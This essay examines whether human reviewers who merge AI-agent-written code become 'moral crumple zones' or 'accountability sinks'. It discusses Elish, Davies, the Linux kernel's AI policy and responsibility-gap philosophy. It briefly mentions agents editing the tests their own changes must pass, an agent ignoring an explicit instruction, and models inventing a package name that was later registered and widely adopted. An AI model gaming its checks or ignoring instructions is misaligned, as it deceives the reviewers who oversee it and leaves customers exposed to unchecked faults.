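# Code reviewers as moral crumple zones and accountability sinks for agent-written software

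## Approving agent-written code, and the two ideas used to criticise it

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little human input. Companies and open-source projects that use agents usually require a person to approve a change, or merge it into the main code, before it ships to customers. By convention, whoever submits, approves or merges a change is responsible for it, regardless of who or what wrote it. Developers often state this ownership rule as "you merged it, you own it".

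Requiring human approval puts a person's name on every change, which gives that person a reason to review it carefully. Critics answer that the reviewer may have had little say over what the agent wrote, how much code arrived or how fast it had to be approved. They argue that the rule mostly makes reviewers take blame that belongs to the tool's makers and the managers who set the process.

Critics of how developers approve agent-written code draw on two ideas from outside software. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the former banking regulator Dan Davies described "accountability sinks", arrangements that stop the complaints of people affected by a decision from changing the system that made it.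 Elish took her cases from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and Davies's best-known examples involve airlines, so applying either idea to a developer reviewing code takes some care.

### From task to production

Suppose a developer of a web service asks an agent to add a page where customers can download old invoices. The agent reads the existing code, edits a dozen files and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes kept separate from the main code until someone accepts it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how the code-hosting company's agent, Copilot, opens the pull request, pushes its changes to it and then requests a review. The developer can reply with comments asking for changes, or take the code and edit it by hand.

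Automated tests run next, and the pull request shows whether they passed. A pass means only that the change did what the tests check. It can mean less when an agent wrote the change, because the agent may have edited the tests too. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers have written about AI agents, singles out this danger.

The reviewer then opens the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes, and presses a button to record her approval. Reviewers vary a good deal in how much they read before approving. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 63% said that they compared an agent's output against the requirements and 56% that they inspected diffs. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%). The approval record holds an account name and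 a time, and does not show which of these checks the reviewer made.

The merge adds the accepted change to the main code. Many teams release automatically within minutes of a merge, so the merge is the last thing a person does before customers get the invoice page. Other teams collect changes and have someone decide when to release them.

Many decisions can pass through this whole process without anyone making them deliberately. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature and in doing so also determines how long the feature keeps user data, whether personal data goes into the logs (the software's record of its own activity) and whether the new page works with a blind user's screen reader. The task description covered none of these choices, and in the diff each one appears as an ordinary line of code, often a sensible-looking default.

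A submitter puts the agent's change forward under her own name, a reviewer checks and approves it, and someone merges it. A programmer working alone may do all three. In a larger company, each step may fall to a different person, and the one who merges may only press a button after a colleague has approved the change.

Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must supply it. The person who asked can still approve the change. The rule treats that person as something close to the author, which makes sense as a guard against people approving their own requests without scrutiny. It also means the approval that counts comes from a colleague who did not set the task and may know little about why the change exists.

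The reviewer no longer has to be human either. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can allow Copilot's review feature to approve pull requests. The setting is off by default, and the feature is still in public preview.

So "whoever submits, approves or merges" can refer to one person or three, and projects that adopt the ownership rule have to choose which role carries the responsibility. The Linux kernel project, for example, holds the human who submits the code responsible.

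### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the invoice page writes customers' home addresses to a log that outside contractors can read, and one of the contractors leaks the log. Five people could give five different answers about who is responsible and all be right, because "responsible" has at least five meanings.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A person or thing has it if the harm would not have happened, or not in the same way, without what they did or failed to do. Here the agent wrote the line, the developer set the task without mentioning logs, the reviewer approved the change, a colleague merged it, and someone had earlier given contractors access to the log. All of them are causes, as is the company that built the agent. Because there are so many causes, showing that someone is one of them does little to show that they are to blame.

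Answerability is the duty to explain a decision and respond to questions about it. In a 1996 paper that Elish draws on, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing tends to erode answerability, and she named four causes: the number of people involved in any large system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and software companies that own their products but decline liability for them. A reviewer can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. For example, "I read the diff, and I took the logging line for the standard one" is a useful answer. Cheong and colleagues remark that a phrase like "the agent decided" names no accountable person.

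Blameworthiness requires more. To deserve blame for an outcome, a person usually has to meet two conditions, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the outcome depended on her in the right way, meaning that she could have acted differently without more hardship than others could fairly expect her to bear. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing, or that her ignorance was her own fault. Whether ignorance is the reviewer's fault often matters in code review. A reviewer who approved the invoice page without opening the diff did not know about the addresses, but she has no excuse, because her job was to look. A reviewer who read three thousand changed lines in the forty minutes her team's schedule allowed, and missed one, is much less at fault for not knowing. A person can meet either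 condition to a greater or lesser degree, and how much blame she deserves varies accordingly.

Cheong and colleagues say that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. They leave open whether approving a large agent-written change amounts to "meaningful human control", a standard that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for autonomous systems in 2018. Roughly, the standard requires that a system respond to the human reasons that matter, and that its results can be traced to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and her own part in it. An approval record traces a change to a person, but it doesn't show whether she had that understanding.

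Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. It can exist without blame, as when employers have to pay for damage caused by an employee's careless work. This is common, and it applies even if the employer took every reasonable care. The law is much less settled on who would pay when a person fails to catch an agent's error. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI reviewer that produces a confident but misleading security report, which an over-reliant developer approves. According to the paper, liability for the resulting breach "becomes difficult to determine".

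Last, somebody has to repair the damage by undoing the change, deleting the log and telling the customers. This duty tends to fall to whoever is able to do it, often the engineer on call that night, who may never have seen the pull request.

The ownership rule does not specify which of these it assigns. In a mild sense, "you own it" means the person who merged the invoice page should help fix it and be ready to explain how it got through. Few developers would object to that. In a strong sense, it means the leak was her fault, which is true only if she in particular met the control and knowledge conditions. Much of the argument about the rule comes from people who accept the mild sense but find that their employer or the public has applied the strong one.

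### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a person protects the technology. When a highly automated system fails, the human nearest the controls takes the moral and legal blame, and the technology's reputation is undamaged. Elish writes that this may happen "accidentally or intentionally". She first posted the paper in 2016, and it grew out of earlier work with Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots.

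Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing in and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish says outright that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that accounts of it focused too narrowly on them. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The presidential commission found faults throughout the system, but wrote early in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Yet managers had run the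 reactor for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging, and workers had tested valves under instructions that cut corners to save money.

The second case is closer to code review because the humans did have the information they needed. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 going from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, flew into ice crystals that blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose was soon so high that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the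 alarm. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and how the cockpit systems gave feedback. Elish found that American news reports led with the pilots. One typical story did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had begun to replace them. It had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

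She uses the crash to make an argument about certification, which is the part of the paper that applies best to software. US regulators certify an autopilot as equipment with a specification, and the specification allows it to hand control back to the pilot if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. An autopilot that disconnects with proper notice has by definition worked correctly, so if the aircraft then crashes, the failure is attributed to the pilot. A federal rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft rules out any other conclusion.

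That reasoning is sound except for its unstated assumption that a failure must belong to one component or the other. Decades of research on human performance suggest that the failure lies in the handover between them. People who have watched a machine do the work for hours lose both attention and skill, and they take over badly in an emergency. No certificate covers the handover, so it cannot be officially counted as the cause of a failure.

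Coding agents fit much the same pattern as the autopilot. GitHub tells users to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly before merging. This is sound advice, but it also makes a human check part of the product's proper use, so when a bad line reaches customers, the product has worked as described and the check has failed. The two cases are similar only in form, since no regulator certifies coding agents and a reviewer normally has hours, while the pilots had seconds. In both, a tool is treated as faultless because its instructions require a careful person to catch its errors.

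Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Someone has to choose a scapegoat, and can choose a person who had no part in what happened. The operators she describes did contribute to the accidents, and no one had to single them out because the design of the control room, the wording of the certificate and the news coverage already made them appear responsible. Dealing with a malicious manager would therefore not remove a crumple zone, because the same arrangement would put the blame on the next operator.

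She also says that automation does not always produce a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain faulty series of commands, the machine released a dose but its display showed an error and no dose, so the technician gave another. Although the technician had typed the wrong commands, the lawsuits went to the manufacturer and a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake".

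Elish offers several reasons for the difference. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault, so there was no early rush to blame somebody. The technician had no way of knowing anything was wrong, except from patients who said they felt pain. The machine also did not work as designed, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, in her account, did.

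A code reviewer is usually more like the pilots than the technician on these tests. The faulty line was on her screen, so anyone can say afterwards that she could have seen it. Anyone can also find her name in the approval record within seconds, long before any inquiry into how the agent came to write the line. In some failures, the reviewer would be more like the technician. A security hole that surfaces two years later gives investigators time to look further, and an agent that ignored an explicit instruction has plainly malfunctioned, much as the Therac-25 did.

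Elish chose the paper's cases to illustrate a mechanism, so they cannot show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, and leaves legal liability aside. She is not against automation, and credits it with making flying much safer overall.

French courts have ruled on one of her cases, the 2009 Air France crash, since she wrote. A criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the judges held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The appeal court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident and broke the chain of causes leading back to the manufacturer.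 It found that Airbus's faults included underestimating the danger of the sensor failure, a cockpit display that did not show the crew early on what had gone wrong, and the lack of a procedure for recovering from a stall.

The court also separated cause from blame. It did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, but the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against them", as they had done what their training allowed. The judgment both supports and complicates Elish's argument. The court traced the failure to the companies, much as she had, but in doing so it showed that blame placed on a moral crumple zone can later be reassigned. That took seventeen years, and the judgment may not be final. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation in *AF447 Flight* (2026), and DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that Air France would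 also appeal.

### Davies's accountability sink

Davies considered the problem from the point of view of the people harmed by a decision. In a passage of his book reproduced in the essay *Accountability sinks*, an airline passenger loses her seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. She complains to the gate attendant, who can do nothing about it, and company policy does not let her speak to anyone who can. She has to respond as if she were dealing with a person, although the airline is communicating with her through a policy.

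In a line quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he writes that for an accountability sink to function, "it has to break a link", which means stopping feedback from the person affected from changing how the system operates. What he calls the fundamental law of accountability is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it, and vice versa. The gate attendant cannot give the seat back, so shouting at her holds nobody to account. The converse matters just as much, because under it whoever wrote the seating policy, and could rewrite it, is accountable for it whether or not a passenger can reach them.

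The law is too simple as a general theory of responsibility because it leaves out knowledge. An official with full power to change a decision may have had no way of learning that it was doing harm. A Working Library fixes this by adding an idea from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who sees an account as a story one tells about how something happened and why the decision looked reasonable at the time. Accountability then requires both the power to change a decision and an understanding of what one meant to do with that power. These two requirements are closely related to the two conditions for blame.

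Davies does not think that accountability sinks are always bad. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he described one as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". He said he had set out to write a book about how terrible this was, but changed his mind a year in. A modern economy is too complicated for individuals to take every decision and answer for it personally, and most people want judges to apply written rules rather than their own preferences. He told Salon that the broken feedback link needs restoring more than accountability as such.

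One of his two descriptions can apply without the other. A system can still respond to feedback when no one owns a decision. Google's engineers, for example, write "blameless postmortems", reports on an outage that look for its contributing causes without faulting any person or team. They reason that people who expect punishment stop reporting problems, so information gets through better when no one is blamed.

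The book's most useful story for thinking about reviewers took place in April 1999, when a flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport near Amsterdam without the right import papers. Nobody could send them on or send them back. A Dutch government department had ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline KLM later said that the employees had acted "formally correctly" but had also made an "assessment mistake". Davies takes the second phrase to mean that the only safeguard was a vague hope that workers would disobey an order if it was grotesque enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect someone to follow orders 99 times in a hundred and then act independently on the hundredth.

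A reviewer is in a better position than that, because refusing is a recognised part of her work. But when nearly every pull request she sees is fine and her team expects it to go through, approving becomes a strong habit. The process then depends on her breaking that habit at the right moment, with little evidence of when that is.

### How one reviewer can be both

The two ideas seem opposed, because a crumple zone puts the blame on one person while Davies's accountability sink leaves nobody to blame. A customer whose address leaked through the invoice page would encounter a crumple zone if the company announced that an engineer had failed to review the change properly, and an accountability sink if it replied that the change had passed all required checks.

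Later writers have conflated the two terms. In *The Reverse Centaur* (2026), a blog post whose title comes from the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow, an accountability sink is the "poor human" who takes the blame when an agent's mistakes get past her. That is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone, but the term is Davies's, so anyone reading about coding agents has to check which meaning a writer intends.

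The slip is understandable, though, because Davies's test is whether feedback gets through, and a blamed person can block feedback as well as an anonymous policy can. Suppose customers complain about the leaked addresses, and the company looks up who approved the pull request. The incident report says that the reviewer missed a logging line and that her manager has reminded her to take more care. The customers get an explanation and the company closes the ticket. The agent still runs with the same configuration, its pull requests are as long as before, the reviewer has just as many to read each day, and the firm that built the agent never hears about any of it. The reviewer took the blame, which makes her a crumple zone if she had little control. She also served as an accountability sink, because blaming her ended the inquiry at the point in the process that could change least.

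Something similar happened before the crash of Flight 447. Air France crews had reported repeated icing incidents with the same type of sensor in 2008 and 2009. The appeal court found that the airline handled the reports badly and never built a working process for learning from them, so the crew of Flight 447 lacked information they needed. In Davies's terms, the link had broken before the crash. Early coverage then focused on the pilots, which gave the public a reason to stop asking about the broken link.

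Moral crumple zones and accountability sinks can also occur separately. A company might reprimand a reviewer unfairly but still reduce the size of its agents' pull requests the following week. The reviewer was then a crumple zone, but the company still learned something. In another case, Copilot might write a change and Copilot's review might approve it, under a setting that an administrator switched on months earlier. If the only reply to a complaint is then that the software passed its checks, no reviewer takes the blame and complaints have no effect, which is Davies's accountability sink in its original form.

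That last possibility is one reason people want a human name on every change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a review system that leaves the final merge to humans and permanently ties each AI-generated classification to the person who authorised it. Cheong and colleagues recommend recording which agent and which configuration produced the change, as well as who approved it. An incident report can then identify a configuration the company can alter, rather than only the approver. In *The Decision No One Authored*, an essay about a recruiter who works with hiring software, the firm can easily name its recruiter, but the work of judgment has gone missing, and without it holding her responsible is no more than "an exercise in finding someone to blame".

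Under Davies's law, how much a reviewer can be accountable for depends on what she was able to change. In the invoice case, she could have rejected the pull request or asked for a smaller one, if she had time to read it and her team would have accepted the delay. She could not have changed the agent's defaults or the number of changes in her queue, so under the law, accountability for those belongs to whoever could have changed them.

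## The case that whoever merges the code owns it

Most defenders of the ownership rule see it as an old custom and see no reason to drop it now that agents write code. Programmers put their names to changes, often ones that somebody else had written, long before machines could write them. The Linux kernel project has turned that custom into one of the best-known written policies on AI-generated code.

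### The rule in its defenders' words

Linux kernel developers email each other changes as patches, each with a "Signed-off-by" line naming a person. The kernel project's policy *AI Coding Assistants*, adopted in April 2026 and since revised, forbids agents to add that line because only a human can legally make the certification it represents. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licence terms, sign off in their own name and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix, but it must never send anything itself.

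The signature covers less than that phrase suggests. According to the Linux kernel's *Submitting patches*, it refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text certifying that the signer wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. Responsibility for that comes from the AI policy and from a companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, under which submitters must understand everything they send and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers (the developers in charge of a part of the kernel) may reject the patch without a detailed review. Dave Hansen wrote in *Documentation*, a patch that proposed these guidelines, that they contained no fundamentally new rules.

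Linux's policy on AI-generated code does not define "full responsibility". The phrase could mean answerability, which requires a person to understand a patch and defend it, or it could mean taking the blame when the patch is wrong. Tom's Hardware chose the harsher reading in the headline of *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, which continues "humans take the fall for mistakes".

As first released, the Linux kernel policy also asked submitters for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and its model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", which records only that a large language model helped. He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The names would matter, however, if the same kind of bug turned up in twenty patches. Without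 them, maintainers could not tell from the tags whether one model had written all twenty, though they could still find the submitters.

In its 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub says that the developer who hits "Merge" is still accountable for code that a model partly wrote. It describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. It also says that developers are responsible for code once they commit it, meaning once they record it in the project's history. The person who commits code is often not the person who merges it, so the article leaves two candidates for who is accountable. GitHub also sells Copilot, and a firm that sells an agent has an obvious reason to prefer an answer that leaves responsibility with its customers. The answer may still be right, and open-source maintainers give much the same one.

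Matteo Collina chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. In *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), he replied to a programmer who had built a tool for analysing a prediction market in two hours without writing or reviewing a line of code. Collina now hands most new issues to an AI first, but he reviews every change that ships. His name is on it, he writes, and "I cannot outsource my accountability". He fears a culture in which "I didn't review it, the AI wrote it" becomes an acceptable excuse. Like every maintainer, he says, he has shipped contributions that he did not fully understand, and the bugs were harder to fix afterwards. Much of the accountability he has in mind is practical, since he will have to fix the bugs.

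In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) also holds that a human must take responsibility however much the AI contributed. He cites an old IBM training saying that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and that accountability is the job of the human in the loop. The saying usually ends with the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. That version limits what people may delegate to a computer, while Osmani's only assigns responsibility for the result.

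Osmani also argues that submitters should tell reviewers the purpose of a pull request in a sentence or two, prove that the change works, state how risky it is and which parts an AI wrote, and point out one or two places that need human judgment. He says that a submitter who cannot do this does not understand the change well enough to ask somebody else to approve it.

Written policies lean the same way. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 118 of 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub had rules on contributors' use of AI. Of those, 88 (74%) required a human in the loop, usually someone who had reviewed the code and could explain it. A larger follow-up, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), classified 281 policies. Two thirds required a high level of human involvement, but only 43% made the contributor accountable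 for the submission. The others did not say whether contributors were accountable.

Practice seems to match this view. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared the writings of four early users of agents in 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. By 2026, agents had taken on much more of the work, but humans had remained accountable.

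Only about one popular project in eight had a policy at all, and Hora and colleagues warn against extending their results to closed-source software. The accountability they counted is also the contributor's, whereas "you merged it, you own it" places it on whoever merges the code. Mastodon, which makes social network software, treats the human contributor as "the sole party responsible", so on its wording whoever merges the code does not own it. The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish and themselves responsible for what they merge and release.

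### Why a person, and why this one

An agent can explain its code when asked, often well, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation, lose its standing in a project or compensate anyone for a leak. Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) likens holding a computer responsible to the Persian king Xerxes ordering his men to whip the sea for bad weather. If anyone has to answer for the code, it must be a person or an organisation that people run. That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the reviewer should be the one to answer, because the submitter, the manager and the company that built the agent can too.

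In the invoice example, the developer could have written the page by hand. She chose to use an agent, knowing that agents make mistakes, and submitted the result under her own name. Someone who knowingly takes a risk usually cannot disown the outcome by saying that she did not foresee the details.

Philosophers disagree about how far a submitter is to blame for bugs in agent-written code. Goetze describes Michael Zimmerman's view that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. Using an agent is not wrong in itself, so on that view a submitter who checked the code carefully is not to blame for a bug she missed. She is to blame if she knew she ought to read the diff and submitted it unread. George Sher's stricter account allows blame even for someone who never realised she was doing anything wrong, if her ignorance came from her own traits,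 such as carelessness. Her accusers would still have to show that she missed the bug because of such a trait and not because of the size of the diff.

A reviewer may have had no part in choosing the agent, but she can refuse what it wrote. Under Davies's law, the power to change a decision makes a person accountable for it, and open source reviewers have that power. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures in project policies against low-quality AI submissions, and almost half consisted of closing the pull request with little or no review. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml turned away a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had time to review it, though the code was not necessarily bad. Others can fairly ask a reviewer why she approved a change she could have refused, though it is less clear how freely an employee can refuse.

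Collina argues that signing for other people's work is nothing new. He spends most of his time reviewing pull requests from contributors he has never met, and he calls AI "just another contributor". Similarly, a kernel maintainer who passes on a patch adds her own sign-off below the author's, so the list of names records the patch's route. In other fields, a senior engineer may sign drawings that junior staff prepared.

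The comparison is imperfect. A kernel maintainer can certify a stranger's patch because the stranger has already certified it, but an agent cannot provide that first certification. Unlike an agent, the stranger also has a reputation to lose. Goetze points out that medicine and law can bar people who breach professional standards from practising. Computing associations rarely discipline anyone, and a programmer they expel can keep working. A profession that punishes its members for signing bad work also gives them a good reason to refuse an employer who asks for it, while programmers mostly have to find their own reasons.

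Someone whose name will appear on a change also has a reason to check it before merging it. GitHub quotes Jon Wiggins, a machine learning engineer, who considers it his job to clean up an agent's code before his name shows up in "git blame", a command that lists who last changed each line.

Reviewers want this from submitters as well. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. Their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a clear rationale, evidence beyond the automated tests, a contributor who replied to comments, and an identifiable person who would own the code after the merge. Without these, the work of explaining and checking the change fell to the reviewer. Applying the ownership rule to submitters therefore protects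 reviewers, because it discourages people from quickly generating a large change and leaving someone else to find out whether it works.

An incentive to check the code helps only if the reviewer can find the fault. The incentive also doesn't obviously require blame, since expecting to have to explain an approval to colleagues may be enough to make someone read the diff.

### Responsibility gaps, and taking responsibility

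If nobody owned what agents write, some failures might be nobody's responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his reasoning, people normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous machine can behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

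Robert Sparrow made a tighter version of the argument in 2007, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains. He argued that responsibility for what an autonomous system causes must fall on its developers, its user or the system itself. He concluded that nobody is responsible, because the humans lack control over what the system does and the system is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.

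Defenders of the ownership rule have a good reply to Sparrow. He was writing about weapons that select their own targets, which leave no moment for a human decision between the machine's choice and the harm. A pull request waits until a person has had the chance to read every line, and the merge is that person's act. On this view, coding agents create no responsibility gap, provided that the review is real. If the reviewer could not have found the fault in the time she had, merging the code gave her neither control nor knowledge, and the gap remains even though the rule makes her the owner.

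Many philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is as serious as Matthias thought. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nothing can close it, with "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to cope. Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* draws on Sven Nyholm's idea that an AI system's "actions" are often joint actions with a group of people, which makes its developers responsible along with its users. These replies remove the worry that nobody is responsible, but they also remove a reason for holding the person who merged the code solely responsible.

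Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm, and asks what the people connected with it owe anyway. Suppose a young child pours gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze calls their position moral entanglement. Because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins, they have reason to take on some of the duties of a person at fault. That reason is stronger the more the connection matters to who they are.

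Goetze applies the idea of entanglement mainly to the professionals who build autonomous systems. They choose the training data and decide when the system is ready, so their intentions are part of how it behaves. When it does harm, they owe an apology, an explanation, compensation where possible, and changes to the system. A submitter who set an agent's task and presented the result as her own is also entangled with it, and the reviewer who approved it is entangled more weakly. But neither can change the model, so the duty to change it stays with the company that built it.

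Kiener (2025) reaches a similar result by comparing responsibility with promises. Kiener defends "strict moral answerability", a duty to answer for harm regardless of fault, and argues that people can take on this duty voluntarily. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a new duty. Similarly, Kiener thinks a person involved in building or using an AI system can make herself answerable for harm it causes, even after the harm has occurred. An organisation can also make accepting this duty a condition of holding a role. A kernel sign-off under the 2026 policy comes close to accepting answerability in this way, because the submitter publicly undertakes to answer for the patch before anything has gone wrong.

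Neither argument extends to blame. Goetze's is about what people owe when they are not blameworthy. Kiener rejects a proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Their proposal is close to the strong sense of "you merged it, you own it". Kiener objects that blame implies fault. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it beforehand, and her agreement cannot make blame fitting if she was not at fault.

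The same reasoning applies to code. A company can make it part of a reviewer's job to explain her approvals and help repair the damage when one goes wrong. But a policy cannot make her blameworthy for a fault she had no fair chance of finding. If she had time to read the diff and never opened it, she deserves blame with or without the policy.

### Volunteers and employees

The kernel's rule seems fair partly because of the people it applies to. A volunteer who sends a patch has chosen the problem, the agent, the size of the patch and when to send it. If she doesn't understand what the agent wrote, she can decide not to send it and lose only the patch. An employee whose team lead assigns her a colleague's agent-written pull request has chosen none of these things. The arguments from voluntary choice and from taking responsibility both depend on the person's own acceptance, and here her employer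 has largely accepted on her behalf.

Defenders of the rule can answer that kernel developers are not all volunteers. Brauner and one of the reviewers of his July patch listed companies after their names, and paid developers follow the same rule as everyone else. An employee has also agreed to review code by taking a job that includes it. This is a fair reply for the duties of explaining and repairing, which can come with a role. It is weaker if the employer changes the job after she has accepted it, for example by introducing agents that triple the number of pull requests she has to read.

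The kernel rule is also a poor precedent because it places full responsibility on the submitter, while the kernel asks much less of reviewers. A reviewer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line to a patch states that she has done a technical review and knows of no problem serious enough to keep the patch out. Under the reviewer's statement in the Linux kernel documentation, she expressly gives no warranty that the patch will work. The line records an opinion she offers by choice. The maintainers who pass the patch on do sign it, but their signatures certify where it came from.

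A company that cites the kernel when it holds a reviewer responsible for an agent's bug has therefore picked the wrong person. The kernel's submitter most resembles an employee who decides to use an agent and submits the result herself, though less so if her manager told her to use it. uv's maintainers are a better model for responsibility at the merge. They take responsibility for what they merge as the group that sets the project's standards and controls its releases. In most companies the reviewer doesn't have that control, and the closest equivalent to that group is her employer.

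## The case that the ownership rule shifts blame onto reviewers

Critics of the ownership rule start with the employee who chose neither the agent nor the task. The best-known term for such an employee is Cory Doctorow's "reverse centaur". His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, defines a centaur as a person who gets help from a machine and a reverse centaur as a human "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine". The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), gives "a programmer reviewing impossible amounts of AI-produced code" as an example, alongside delivery drivers and warehouse workers.

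### The reverse centaur

The difference is who decides how to use the machine. In *AI software assistants make the hardest kinds of bugs to spot* (2025), Doctorow describes a programmer who lets an AI make a first attempt at CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks. The chore is tedious, and anyone can check the result by opening the page in a few browsers. This programmer is a centaur, free to stop using the tool wherever it fails. In *The Reverse Centaur*, a software engineer writes that he enjoys handing small tasks to an AI this way, but finds it "depressing and alienating" when agents write all the code and engineers only grade it.

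Doctorow expects employers to prefer the second arrangement because it saves money. He points out in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* (2024) that replacing a programmer with an AI saves nothing if the company must hire two people to take turns reading the AI's code closely. Each reviewer therefore has to get through a lot of code. In a December 2025 lecture quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow said investors are promised an AI that does a worker's job, with the boss and the AI company each getting half of the worker's salary.

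The pace matters more because the faults are hard to see. People are bad at watching for things that almost never happen. Doctorow compares reviewers with American airport screeners, who find water bottles all day but keep missing the guns and bombs that testers try to smuggle through.

Doctorow also thinks an agent's errors look more like correct code than a person's errors do. A language model produces whatever is most probable given its training, so it tends to go wrong where the world departs from the usual pattern. For example, AI models kept writing code that loaded a library (a package of ready-made code) called "huggingface-cli". No library had that name, though the real one would have if developers named things consistently. A security researcher published a harmless package under the invented name, and many companies built it into their software. Doctorow says their reviewers missed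 the error because it looked so plausible. Looking the name up would not have helped much, because the package existed by then.

In *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025), Doctorow writes that the human is there less to catch the AI's errors than "to catch the blame" for them, and he uses Elish's term, moral crumple zone. In his main example, a division of the publisher Hearst had a freelance writer produce a 64-page summer supplement alone. Its list of recommended books was full of titles that an AI had made up. The writer's name was on the list, so the public mocked him. Doctorow concedes that nobody knows whether the writer's boss told him to use AI. But he argues that the workload ruled out doing the job well, so the writer was in effect "being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

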